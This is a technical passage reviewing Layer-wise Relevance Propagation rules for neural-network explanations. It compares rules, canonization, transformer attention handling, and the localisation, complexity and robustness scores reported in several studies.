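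There is less agreement about which layers each rule belongs in. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), an earlier paper by Gibaru and Nyiri, describes LRP-γ as the rule for the lower layers, where the relevance is close to the map people will see and should be smooth. It allows either LRP-γ or LRP-ε for the higher layers. Sarpong and Commey instead associate LRP-γ with the upper layers.

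Many composites assign rules by layer type rather than depth. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, use two such composites, both of which apply the ε rule to fully connected layers. For convolutional layers, one, called ε+, uses α1β0 and the other uses α2β1. In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers at the top, this amounts to assigning rules by depth. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, so there ε+ is z+ almost everywhere. The same composite can therefore result in a rather different mix of rules in two networks. The name "LRP-α2β1" is also ambiguous, because Pahde and colleagues use it in their tables for the composite, while Gibaru and Nyiri use the corresponding weights throughout the network.

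The best rule for one kind of network is not necessarily the best for another. Sarpong and Commey write that composites are more faithful to the model than any single rule, which may be true of photograph classifiers. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared LRP rules on a network that classifies graphs, using synthetic graphs so that the nodes carrying the signal (the true nodes) were known. When the true nodes formed a regular structure, such as a hub or a pathway, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked one of them first, put about 93–98% of the relevance on them, and consistently did better than z+ and αβ. When the signal was sparse, every rule did badly, with only about 17–23% of the relevance on true nodes.

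### The rules compared on VGG-16

Comparisons of rules on photographs often change several things at once, but Gibaru and Nyiri varied only the rule for weighted sums, so differences between their maps come from that rule. They used one trained VGG-16 throughout. For each map, they applied the same rule at every weighted sum and winner-take-all at every max-pooling layer.

They measured faithfulness on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet collection:

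1. Divide the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and add up the relevance in each patch.
2. Blur the patches one after another, starting with the most relevant, and record the network's output.
3. Repeat this, starting with the least relevant patch.
4. Subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

The result is called ABPC, and higher is better. If the map ranks the patches well, blurring the top patches lowers the output quickly, while blurring the bottom ones barely changes it. Localisation is again the share of absolute relevance that falls inside the animal, measured on 200 photographs of cats and dogs.

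| Rule | ABPC | Relevance on the animal | Relevance left to biases | Negative relevance in the pixel map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 92% | 50% |
| LRP-z+ | 0.431 | 0.816 | 16% | 0% |
| LRPN with weights 2, −1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 32% | 20% |
| LRPN with activity weights | 0.419 | 0.785 | 10% | 0% |
| SRP | 0.329 | 0.642 | 9% | 0% |
| SRP₁ | 0.427 | 0.820 | 40% | 2% |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

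The largest difference by far is between LRP-0, whose ABPC is close to that of the random map, and the rest. Some of this gap arises because the test adds up pixel values over each patch. The LRP-0 map alternates between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, so its values largely cancel and the ranking of the patches depends on small remainders. LRP-0 does much better than the random map on the localisation score, which uses absolute values that cannot cancel. I would not conclude from the ABPC alone that LRP-0 contains almost no information about the network.

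The choice between z+ and the weights 2 and −1 made no measurable difference to faithfulness, as measured by ABPC. The mean difference per photograph was 0.000, with an uncertainty of 0.003. The choice did affect localisation. The rule with weights 2 and −1, which includes negative relevance, put 85.5% on the animal, compared with 81.6% for z+.

In Gibaru and Nyiri's own proposal, the activity weights, α is the unit's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and β is 1 − α. Because β is then positive, inputs that suppressed the unit also receive positive relevance. If the example unit's activation of 4 is half the largest in the layer, both weights are 0.5, and the contributions of +6, +3 and −5 receive 1.33, 0.67 and 2, so the suppressing input gets as much as the other two combined. The resulting map shows how much a pixel was involved, but not whether it counted for or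 against the class. Its ABPC is still 0.419, close to that of z+. Gibaru and Nyiri remark that maps that cover the object score better on ABPC, which would explain why the treatment of suppressing inputs affects the score so little.

SRP, another of their proposals, balances relevance over the whole network at once rather than unit by unit. It follows edges and textures in the lower layers and puts only 64.2% of its relevance on the animal, not far above the random map. SRP₁, which also counts negative contributions, comes close to z+ on both scores but takes 93 seconds per photograph instead of 0.16.

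The share left to the biases poorly predicts the values in the other columns. LRP-0 leaves the most and has the lowest ABPC of the actual rules, but SRP leaves the least and has the second lowest. The rule with weights 2 and −1 leaves twice as much as z+ but has the same ABPC.

### Batch normalisation and canonization

VGG-16 in its original form has no normalisation layers, but most later convolutional networks do. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to make training more stable. Once training is over, its settings no longer change, and it computes

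$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = s\,(x - \mu) + t$$

where $\mu$ is a stored mean, $s$ combines a learned scale with the stored variance, and $t$ is a learned shift. If the layer comes directly after a convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a single convolution can do the work of both:

$$w' = s\,w, \qquad b' = s\,(b - \mu) + t$$

Replacing the two layers with this one is called canonization. The network computes the same function as before, but many LRP rules give a different map. Suppose a convolution has contributions of +6, +3 and −11, which add up to −2, and the normalisation layer adds 4 (so $s = 1$, $\mu = -4$ and $t = 0$). The output is 2, and the unit receives a relevance of 2. If we apply z+ to the layers separately, the normalisation layer has an input of −2 and a constant of 4, so the constant takes all the relevance and none reaches the image through this unit. After merging, the positive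 contributions are 6, 3 and a bias of 4, so the two inputs get 0.92 and 0.46, and the bias gets 0.62.

LRP-0 gives 6, 3 and −11 to the inputs and 4 to the constant in both versions if it counts the constants as contributions. Canonization also does not affect gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the function, so Pahde and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

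Merging is harder in architectures such as DenseNets, which place a ReLU between the normalisation layer and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues first swap the ReLU and the normalisation layer, replacing the ReLU with a version whose threshold is the value at which the normalisation layer would output zero. If a convolution follows the normalisation layer and pads the edges of the image with zeros, the merged bias varies with position. In their supplementary example, with a two-by-two filter of ones and a shift of 1, the bias is 4 in the interior, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners, because the shift does not apply to the padding.

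They tested whether canonization improves the maps by scoring four networks, before and after merging, on ImageNet photographs from 50 classes. In the table, concentration is their complexity score, which is higher when the attribution falls on fewer pixels. Sensitivity is their robustness score, and lower is better. EB is Excitation Backprop, which uses α1β0 in every layer.

| Network and rules | Concentration | Faithfulness | Relevance in the object's box | Sensitivity |
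|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, EB | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| VGG-16, α2β1 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VGG-16, ε+ | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18, EB | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, α2β1 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, ε+ | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
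| EfficientNet-B0, EB | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ε+ | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121, EB | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.17 |
| DenseNet-121, α2β1 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| DenseNet-121, ε+ | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

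Canonization usually improves localisation, and it improves faithfulness or leaves it unchanged in all but one row. DenseNet-121 benefits most. Before canonization, its maps concentrated on small groups of pixels, which helped their complexity score, but their low faithfulness suggests that the network did not rely on these pixels.

EfficientNet-B0 is the main exception. With the α2β1 composite, both faithfulness and localisation fall after merging, and Pahde and colleagues conclude that this composite does not suit the network. Excitation Backprop also localises worse there, which they do not discuss. That drop may be specific to the photographs. On Pascal VOC, where objects are less often in the centre, merging raised the share of relevance on the object from 0.26 to 0.37 for Excitation Backprop on the same network, but again lowered it for α2β1, from 0.37 to 0.34.

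Results for robustness are mixed. For both composites, sensitivity gets at least slightly worse on every network except DenseNet-121, where it improves a lot. With ε+ on EfficientNet-B0, for example, sensitivity rises from 0.12 to 0.21. Excitation Backprop becomes less sensitive on all four networks.

The same table offers a small test of composites, because ε+ and Excitation Backprop differ only in the rule for fully connected layers. After merging, ε+ scores 0.01 to 0.03 higher on faithfulness across all four networks. This supports using a separate rule for those layers, but many of the changes from canonization are larger. A paper that compares two LRP variants therefore needs to report whether it merged the normalisation layers, especially if it also includes a gradient method, which merging cannot affect.

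### GELU and layer normalisation

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with the GELU, a smooth function that multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The GELU gives 0.84 for an input of 1 and −0.16 for an input of −1. A unit with a negative sum therefore has a negative activation, whereas with the ReLU its activation would be zero.

These networks also tend to use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the current activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both values separately for each image, so one cannot merge it into a neighbouring layer. It also makes the products of input and gradient in Gradient×Input sum to zero, because doubling all the layer's inputs leaves its output unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant. This would explain the warning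 in HiLRP about relevance that sums to zero for each patch. The usual remedy is to hold the standard deviation constant during the backward pass, which makes the layer linear.

Gibaru and Nyiri did this for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELU units, layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. They split relevance at the GELU units in the same way as at ReLU units and used the same 200 Imagenette photographs as before.

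z+ lost 45% of the network's output in the median photograph. The loss occurs where a residual connection adds two negative numbers. If the two are −2 and −1, there is no positive contribution to receive the relevance, and it disappears. LRPN with weights 1 and 0 is the same rule with a fallback: it divides the relevance among the negative contributions if there are no others, here in the ratio 2 to 1. With this change the rule conserved the output.

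α2β1 ran into the opposite problem. With the weights 2 and −1, LRPN conserved the output as a signed sum, but the absolute relevance grew to 21 times the output in the median photograph. Large positive and negative values almost cancelled.

LRP-0 was no longer the same as Gradient×Input, and the rank correlation between their maps was only 0.12. They differ for two reasons. The first is the gate at the GELU. LRP-0 uses the ratio of output to input, $\Phi(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The gradient uses the slope, which is 1.08 at an input of 1 and −0.08 at an input of −1, so the two gates have opposite signs at −1. The second is that LRP-0 holds the standard deviation constant and the gradient does not. LRP-0 had an ABPC of 0.216, compared with 0.063 for Gradient×Input.

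LRPN with weights 1 and 0, the positive-only rule, also had an ABPC of 0.216 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so it lost the advantage it had on VGG-16, where its ABPC was about eight times that of LRP-0. The activity weights did best, with 0.249. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pixels that these weights ranked most relevant and blurred the rest, the network still chose the right class for 47% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 41% for the weights 1 and 0. These results cover only one network of each kind, but they are a good reason not to assume that a ranking of rules on VGG-16 holds for a modern architecture.

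### Attention

Transformers pose a further problem because a rule for weighted sums needs fixed weights, and attention weights depend on the input. Attention computes these weights with a softmax and uses them to average a set of vectors called values, which also depend on the input.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways around this. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the values and the attention weights, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax.

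Splitting a product's attribution equally between its two factors makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For example, a network might compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 instead. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in either order. Both orders compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. The z+ rule also violated it in the batch normalisation example.

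You and colleagues confirmed this on a small attention network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network has no softmax, so it can multiply its matrices in either order and get the same answer. The AttnLRP maps for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave identical maps. However, the Integrated Gradients maps were inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing each pixel. For AttnLRP, this correlation was close to zero for both orders.

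They then tested both rules on BERT, a language model with a softmax in every attention layer. On short film reviews, the correlation between relevance scores and the effect of removing each word was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. A faithfulness score based on removing words in order of relevance was slightly better for AttnLRP on the short reviews and for CP-LRP on the long ones. You and colleagues suggest extending canonization to attention by treating larger blocks as single units in the backward pass, but leave developing such a method to future work.

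## Effects on localisation and complexity scores

Complexity scores measure only how concentrated an attribution map's relevance is, while localisation scores also depend on where in the image it falls. A change of propagation rule can therefore improve one score and worsen the other.

### Definitions

Let $R_i$ be the relevance of pixel $i$, $R_i^+$ its positive part and $a_i$ its absolute value. The image has $n$ pixels, and the mask $M$ contains the $K$ pixels of the annotated object. Let $p_i = a_i / \sum_j a_j$ be pixel $i$'s share of the absolute relevance, and let $a_{(1)}, \dots, a_{(n)}$ be the absolute values in ascending order.

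| Score | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | share of images whose most relevant pixel lies in $M$ | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | $\sum_{i \in M} R_i \,/\, \sum_i R_i$ | higher |
| Attribution Localisation | $\sum_{i \in M} R_i^+ \,/\, \sum_i R_i^+$ | higher |
| Relevance rank accuracy | share of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie in $M$ | higher |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | lower |
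| Gini sparseness | $\sum_k (2k - n - 1)\, a_{(k)} \,/\, (n \sum_k a_{(k)})$ | higher |
| Effective complexity | number of pixels with $a_i > t$, for a threshold $t$ | lower |

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Attribution Localisation is Quantus's name for a ratio that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed, and it differs from mass accuracy only if the map contains negative relevance. The Pointing Game uses only one pixel per image.

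Entropy is easier to interpret as a number of pixels, since a map with entropy $H$ is as spread out as one that divides its relevance equally among $e^H$ pixels. The Gini index is 0 for a uniform map and $1 - 1/n$ for an $n$-pixel map with a single nonzero pixel, which is almost 1 for a photograph. The concentration scores of Pahde and colleagues in the previous section are Gini indices.

Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change its entropy or Gini index, but it does change its effective complexity, at least in the simple form that Quantus uses. A rule such as α2β1, which inflates absolute relevance, can therefore push more pixels over the metric's threshold unless the tester rescales the maps first.

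### The three pooling rules in one window

In the example window with rows (4, 3) and (2, 1) and a relevance of 10, winner-take-all gave the map (10, 0, 0, 0), proportional sharing gave (4, 3, 2, 1), and equal sharing gave 2.5 everywhere. The table lists the scores of these maps for an object that covers either the left column (activations 4 and 2) or the right column (3 and 1). An asterisk marks an average over random tie-breaks.

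| Score | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Equal-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy, object on the left | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mass accuracy, object on the right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rank accuracy, object on the left | 0.67* | 0.5 | 0.5* |
| Rank accuracy, object on the right | 0.33* | 0.5 | 0.5* |
| Pointing Game, object on the left | 1 | 1 | 0.5* |
| Pointing Game, object on the right | 0 | 0 | 0.5* |
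| Entropy | 0 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Gini sparseness | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effective complexity, $t = 0.5$ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective complexity, $t = 2.6$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Winner-take-all has the best entropy and Gini index wherever the object is. Its mass accuracy is the best of the three if the largest activation lies on the object and the worst if it does not. Winner-take-all and proportional sharing get the same Pointing Game score because both give the most relevance to the same position. Effective complexity depends heavily on the threshold. With $t = 2.6$, equal sharing gets a perfect score of 0 because none of its four values is large enough to count.

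The result for entropy holds for any image, not just for this window. If the windows do not overlap and no relevance is negative, the entropy below a pooling layer is

$$H_{\text{below}} = H_{\text{above}} + \sum_w p_w H_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of the relevance that arrives at window $w$ and $H_w$ is the entropy within that window. Winner-take-all makes every $H_w$ zero. Equal sharing makes every $H_w$ equal to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the maximum for four positions, and proportional sharing is somewhere in between. On a finished map the order is only very likely, because the convolutional layers further down spread the relevance again.

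There is no such guarantee for localisation. If a window lies entirely inside or outside the object, all three rules give the object the same mass, so only windows that cross the object's edge can change the score. In VGG-16, a window in the lowest pooling layer corresponds to 2 by 2 pixels of the image and a window in the highest to 32 by 32, so the upper pooling layers can move relevance furthest across the edge.

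Suppose that all edge windows resemble the example and receive equal relevance, and that the largest activation lies on the object in 70% of them. The object's average share is then 0.7 under winner-take-all, 0.54 under proportional sharing and 0.5 under equal sharing. If it lies there in only 30% of them, the shares are 0.3, 0.46 and 0.5. A good classifier's strongest activations probably do lie on the object more often than not, so winner-take-all should localise somewhat better on average. However, this depends on the network and the photographs, and it could fail for a network that relies on the background.

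### Negative relevance

Mass accuracy is a true share only if no relevance is negative. In the previous section, a unit with contributions of +6, +3 and −5 received a relevance of 4. Suppose its three inputs are pixels and the object covers only the first. Three common ways to compute the object's share are keeping the signs, dropping the negative values and taking absolute values.

| Rule | Map | Signed | Positive only | Absolute |
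|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6, 3, −5 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 5.33, 2.67, −4 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | 4.8, 2.4, −3.2 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| LRP-z+ | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When attributions keep their signs, LRP-0 ranks first and z+ last. Taking absolute values reverses the ranking, and keeping only positive values makes all four rules tie. The signed ratio can also be negative. If the object covers the third pixel instead, LRP-0 scores −5/4 = −1.25. The ratio has no upper limit either. When the contribution of −5 becomes −8.9, LRP-0 gives the first pixel 240 out of a total of 4, a ratio of 60.

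Taking absolute values keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it treats evidence against the class like evidence for it. If the object is on the third pixel, which lowered the output, LRP-0 still gets 0.36, while z+ gets 0. Absolute values also penalise a map for marking a dog as evidence against "cat", which may be correct. Dropping the negative values avoids both problems, but then the score does not measure whether the negative relevance is in a sensible place.

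How much the choice matters depends on the rule. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derived how much absolute relevance a unit passes on under LRP-γ for each unit of relevance it receives:

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

Here $c$ is the total size of the unit's negative contributions divided by the total size of its positive ones, which is 5/9 in the example. The factor is 3.5 for γ = 0, 2.6 for γ = 0.25, 1.8 for γ = 1 and 1.1 for γ = 10. As the factor approaches 1, the negative relevance disappears and the three versions of the score converge.

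Published studies calculate localisation scores differently. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count only positive relevance. For their ImageNet maps, Pahde and colleagues add up the three colour channels of each pixel and define mass accuracy as a ratio of sums, with no step that removes negative values.

Combining the colour channels raises a similar problem. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried ten ways of turning three channel values into one non-negative number and reported the best for each method and score. For mass accuracy, sums of squares scored best. Squaring makes a map more concentrated. In the example window, it turns the proportional map (4, 3, 2, 1) into (16, 9, 4, 1), which raises the left column's share from 0.6 to 0.67 and lowers the right column's from 0.4 to 0.33.

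On real maps the effect can be much larger. Pahde and colleagues scored LRP on the simpler CLEVR-XAI questions with two ways of combining the channels after propagation. Mass accuracy was 0.83 with the sum of squared positive values and 0.46 with the largest absolute value. Rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels, barely changed, at 0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

### LRP presets on photographs

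Before the study by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, people mostly justified composites by looking at the maps. The study compared composites with single rules on CaffeNet, using about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, and on VGG-16, using the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Pascal VOC images often show objects of several classes, so the researchers scored each class in an image separately.

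Their composites use the ε rule or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Some also use the flat rule in the input layer. Their main score is Attribution Localisation ($\mu$), with bounding boxes as masks. A high $\mu$ is easy to get when the object is large, so they also report $\mu_w = \mu \, n / K$, which gives more weight to small objects. A uniform map has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

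| Preset | VOC, $\mu$ | VOC, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat input layer | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| Composite with α1β0 and flat input layer | 0.535 | 2.598 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 0.504 | 2.475 | 0.693 | 1.797 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
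| α2β1 in every layer | 0.452 | 1.843 | 0.706 | 1.702 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |

(The original table gives two ImageNet rows the same label. The row with a $\mu_w$ of 1.797 is presumably the composite with α2β1.)

On Pascal VOC, every composite beats every single rule on both scores. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the parameters of its rules. The ImageNet results support this conclusion less clearly. On $\mu$, α2β1 in every layer beats three of the four composites, and on $\mu_w$ it nearly ties with two of them. The best composite clearly leads only for small objects. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, its $\mu$ is 0.397, compared with 0.332 for α2β1 in every layer.

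LRP-0 is the best single rule on Pascal VOC and the worst on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor ImageNet result to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes the map noisier. The αβ rules tend to give relevance to every object in the picture, whatever its class. This lowers their scores more on Pascal VOC than on ImageNet, because Pascal VOC images often contain another object.

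The effect of the flat rule also depends on the rule above it. On Pascal VOC, adding the flat rule to the input layer raises $\mu_w$ by 0.24 for the composite with α2β1 but lowers it by 0.07 for the composite with α1β0. The best preset depends on the score. On Pascal VOC, the composite with α1β0 has the best $\mu$, while the composite with α2β1 and the flat rule has the best $\mu_w$.

### When mass and rank disagree

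Pahde and colleagues report mass accuracy and rank accuracy for seven networks on ImageNet, and the best rule set often differs between the two. After they merged the normalisation layers, the α2β1 composite had the highest Gini index of their three rule sets on all seven networks and the highest mass accuracy on five, but its rank accuracy was the lowest or joint lowest on all seven. On VGG-16, for example, α2β1 had a mass accuracy of 0.77 and a rank accuracy of 0.67, while ε+, the composite with α1β0, scored 0.71 on both. On Pascal VOC, the same network again had a higher mass accuracy with α2β1 (0.44 against 0.40) and a higher rank accuracy with ε+ (0.47 against 0.41).

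The concentration of relevance in the α2β1 maps could explain this. If a few strong pixels on the object carry most of the relevance, mass accuracy is high. Rank accuracy, however, counts as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains, which for a large box can be half of the image. Most of these pixels are weak, and their order may be little better than chance. Negative relevance may also contribute, since it can inflate a signed mass ratio and moves the object pixels that receive it to the bottom of the ranking.

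The two composites' faithfulness scores differ by at most 0.02 on five of the networks, but ε+ scores clearly better on the two EfficientNets, for example 0.24 against 0.13 on EfficientNet-B4. These scores are not enough to determine which composite is better. On both EfficientNets, the α2β1 maps are slightly more concentrated but not more faithful.

### Searching for the best γ

LRP-γ allows a finer comparison, because γ can take any non-negative value. Pahde and colleagues searched for good values on VGG-13 with batch normalisation, a smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups (low, middle and high convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and gave each group a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. They tested all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 settings.

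A high γ in the low convolutional layers improved localisation, complexity and faithfulness scores. The maps also contained less noise, which fits the formula above, because these layers hardly amplify relevance of opposite signs when γ is high. However, the best combination of values for the four groups was different for each score, and the corresponding maps looked different. Canonization also changed which γ in the low layers was best for faithfulness. A high γ is therefore a fairly safe choice for the lowest layers, but no single γ is best for the whole network.

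Pahde and colleagues mainly show the effect of one group of layers at a time, averaged over all settings of the other three. These averages can hide interactions. A γ with a mediocre average score could still be the best choice for a particular setting of the other layers.

Maeß and colleagues measured entropy along a single range of γ values. They used LRP-γ in the first three blocks of VGG-16 and in almost all layers of a small network for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 100 images for each network. They also measured faithfulness by removing the most relevant 5% of the pixels, and computed a score of their own that combines low noise with differences between the maps for different classes. The best values of γ were:

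| Score | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Low noise and class differences combined | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Entropy is lowest at an intermediate γ. When γ is very small, noise spreads relevance over the whole image, and when it is very large, the map becomes coarse and again covers too many pixels. On VGG-16, entropy is lowest at γ = 0.30, which Maeß and colleagues elsewhere use as their example of a γ so high that the maps may no longer distinguish between classes. Tuning γ for low entropy alone could therefore produce a clean map that would look much the same for another class.

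Low entropy does not guarantee a clean map either. Maeß and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Its maps had the lowest entropy with the least smoothing, when they were clearly unstable. Entropy depends only on each pixel's share of the total attribution, so a map with very strong noise on a few pixels counts as concentrated.

### Is the object really the evidence?

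All the localisation results above assume that the network bases its decision on the object. The horse classifier is one counterexample, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites others, such as image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach or that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A rule that moves relevance from the true evidence to the nearest object would raise the localisation score and make the map less accurate.

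Kohlbrenner and colleagues used their own networks to test the assumption that a network relies mostly on the object. They covered either the object or the rest of the photograph with the average colour and measured the change in the logit. Covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the rest did, especially for small objects. This is good evidence that the object usually matters most, but it is an average over many photographs, so the background may still determine the result for some of them. A photograph with a large blank area is also unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the blank area itself.

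The CLEVR-XAI benchmark is meant to remove this doubt by controlling the images. They are computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and the network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background contains no useful information, and the question determines which object matters. The program that generates the scenes has the position of every object, so it can produce exact masks. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

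The table shows average scores on the simple questions that the network answered correctly. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map at the last convolutional layer and enlarges it.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 with a special input rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
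| Excitation Backprop (α1β0 everywhere) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The top two rows differ only in the input layer, where using LRP's box rule, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values, adds 0.05 to the mass accuracy. Other choices mattered more. LRP scored very badly with the ε rule in every layer, and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the reference image was black instead of the average colour. The researchers tuned every method on the benchmark itself, so the table shows each method's score at its best settings, which a user without masks would have to guess.

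Object size has a large effect even here. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels in 128×128 images, Gradient×Input's score rises from 0.43 to 0.77, and its gap to LRP shrinks from 0.42 to 0.14.

In this test, α1β0 in every hidden layer did at least as well as the composites, whereas on photographs it was the worst single rule on Pascal VOC and trailed the best composite on ImageNet. The difference between the tasks plausibly explains this. A photograph classifier processes the image in much the same way for every class until the layers near the output, where a positive-only rule discards contributions that distinguish one class from another. In the CLEVR-XAI network, the question enters much earlier and the forward pass already gives the relevant object more weight, so a positive-only rule can trace relevance back to that object. A ranking of rules from one of these tasks may therefore not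 apply to the other.

Even in controlled images, objects cast shadows, which lie outside the masks but could reveal an object's shape. The researchers therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order. The researchers conclude that the network also relies mainly on the object for the other questions. That inference is somewhat circular because it relies on maps from the methods being tested, but the masks are hard to dispute for the colour questions.

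Even a correct mask only limits where the evidence can be. A network might use just ten pixels of a sphere to identify its colour, even if the sphere's mask contains 400. An accurate map would mark only those ten and have perfect mass accuracy. But rank accuracy considers the 400 top-ranked pixels, and 390 of them would have no relevance and be ranked in arbitrary order. Rank accuracy therefore partly measures how well a map fills the object, which favours rules that spread relevance.

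The gap between mask and evidence is clearest when the network answers wrongly. In one scene, the network was asked the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". Most of the maps highlighted a small brown cylinder nearby, which would explain the answer, yet every method had a mass accuracy of 0.0. For this reason, the researchers excluded wrongly answered questions from their comparison. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, by contrast, computed their maps for the true class whether or not the network had predicted it.

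## Effects on robustness scores

A tiny perturbation of an image can switch a ReLU unit on or off, or change which activation in a pooling window is largest. Propagation rules affect robustness scores because they determine whether the attribution map then changes gradually or abruptly.

### Measuring the change

Let $R(x)$ be the map for image $x$ and $\delta$ a perturbation. Three scores are common, and lower is better for all of them:

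$$\text{Maximum Sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \lVert R(x+\delta) - R(x) \rVert$$

$$\text{Average Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert R(x+\delta_k) - R(x) \rVert$$

$$\text{local Lipschitz estimate} = \max_{0 < \lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert R(x+\delta) - R(x) \rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined Maximum Sensitivity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They estimate it by drawing random perturbations within the radius $r$ and keeping the largest change. Average Sensitivity takes the mean over such draws. People usually trace it to *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), which made low sensitivity one of three criteria for a good explanation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends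 considering the maximum even when the average looks acceptable, because a single large deviation may matter in high-stakes uses.

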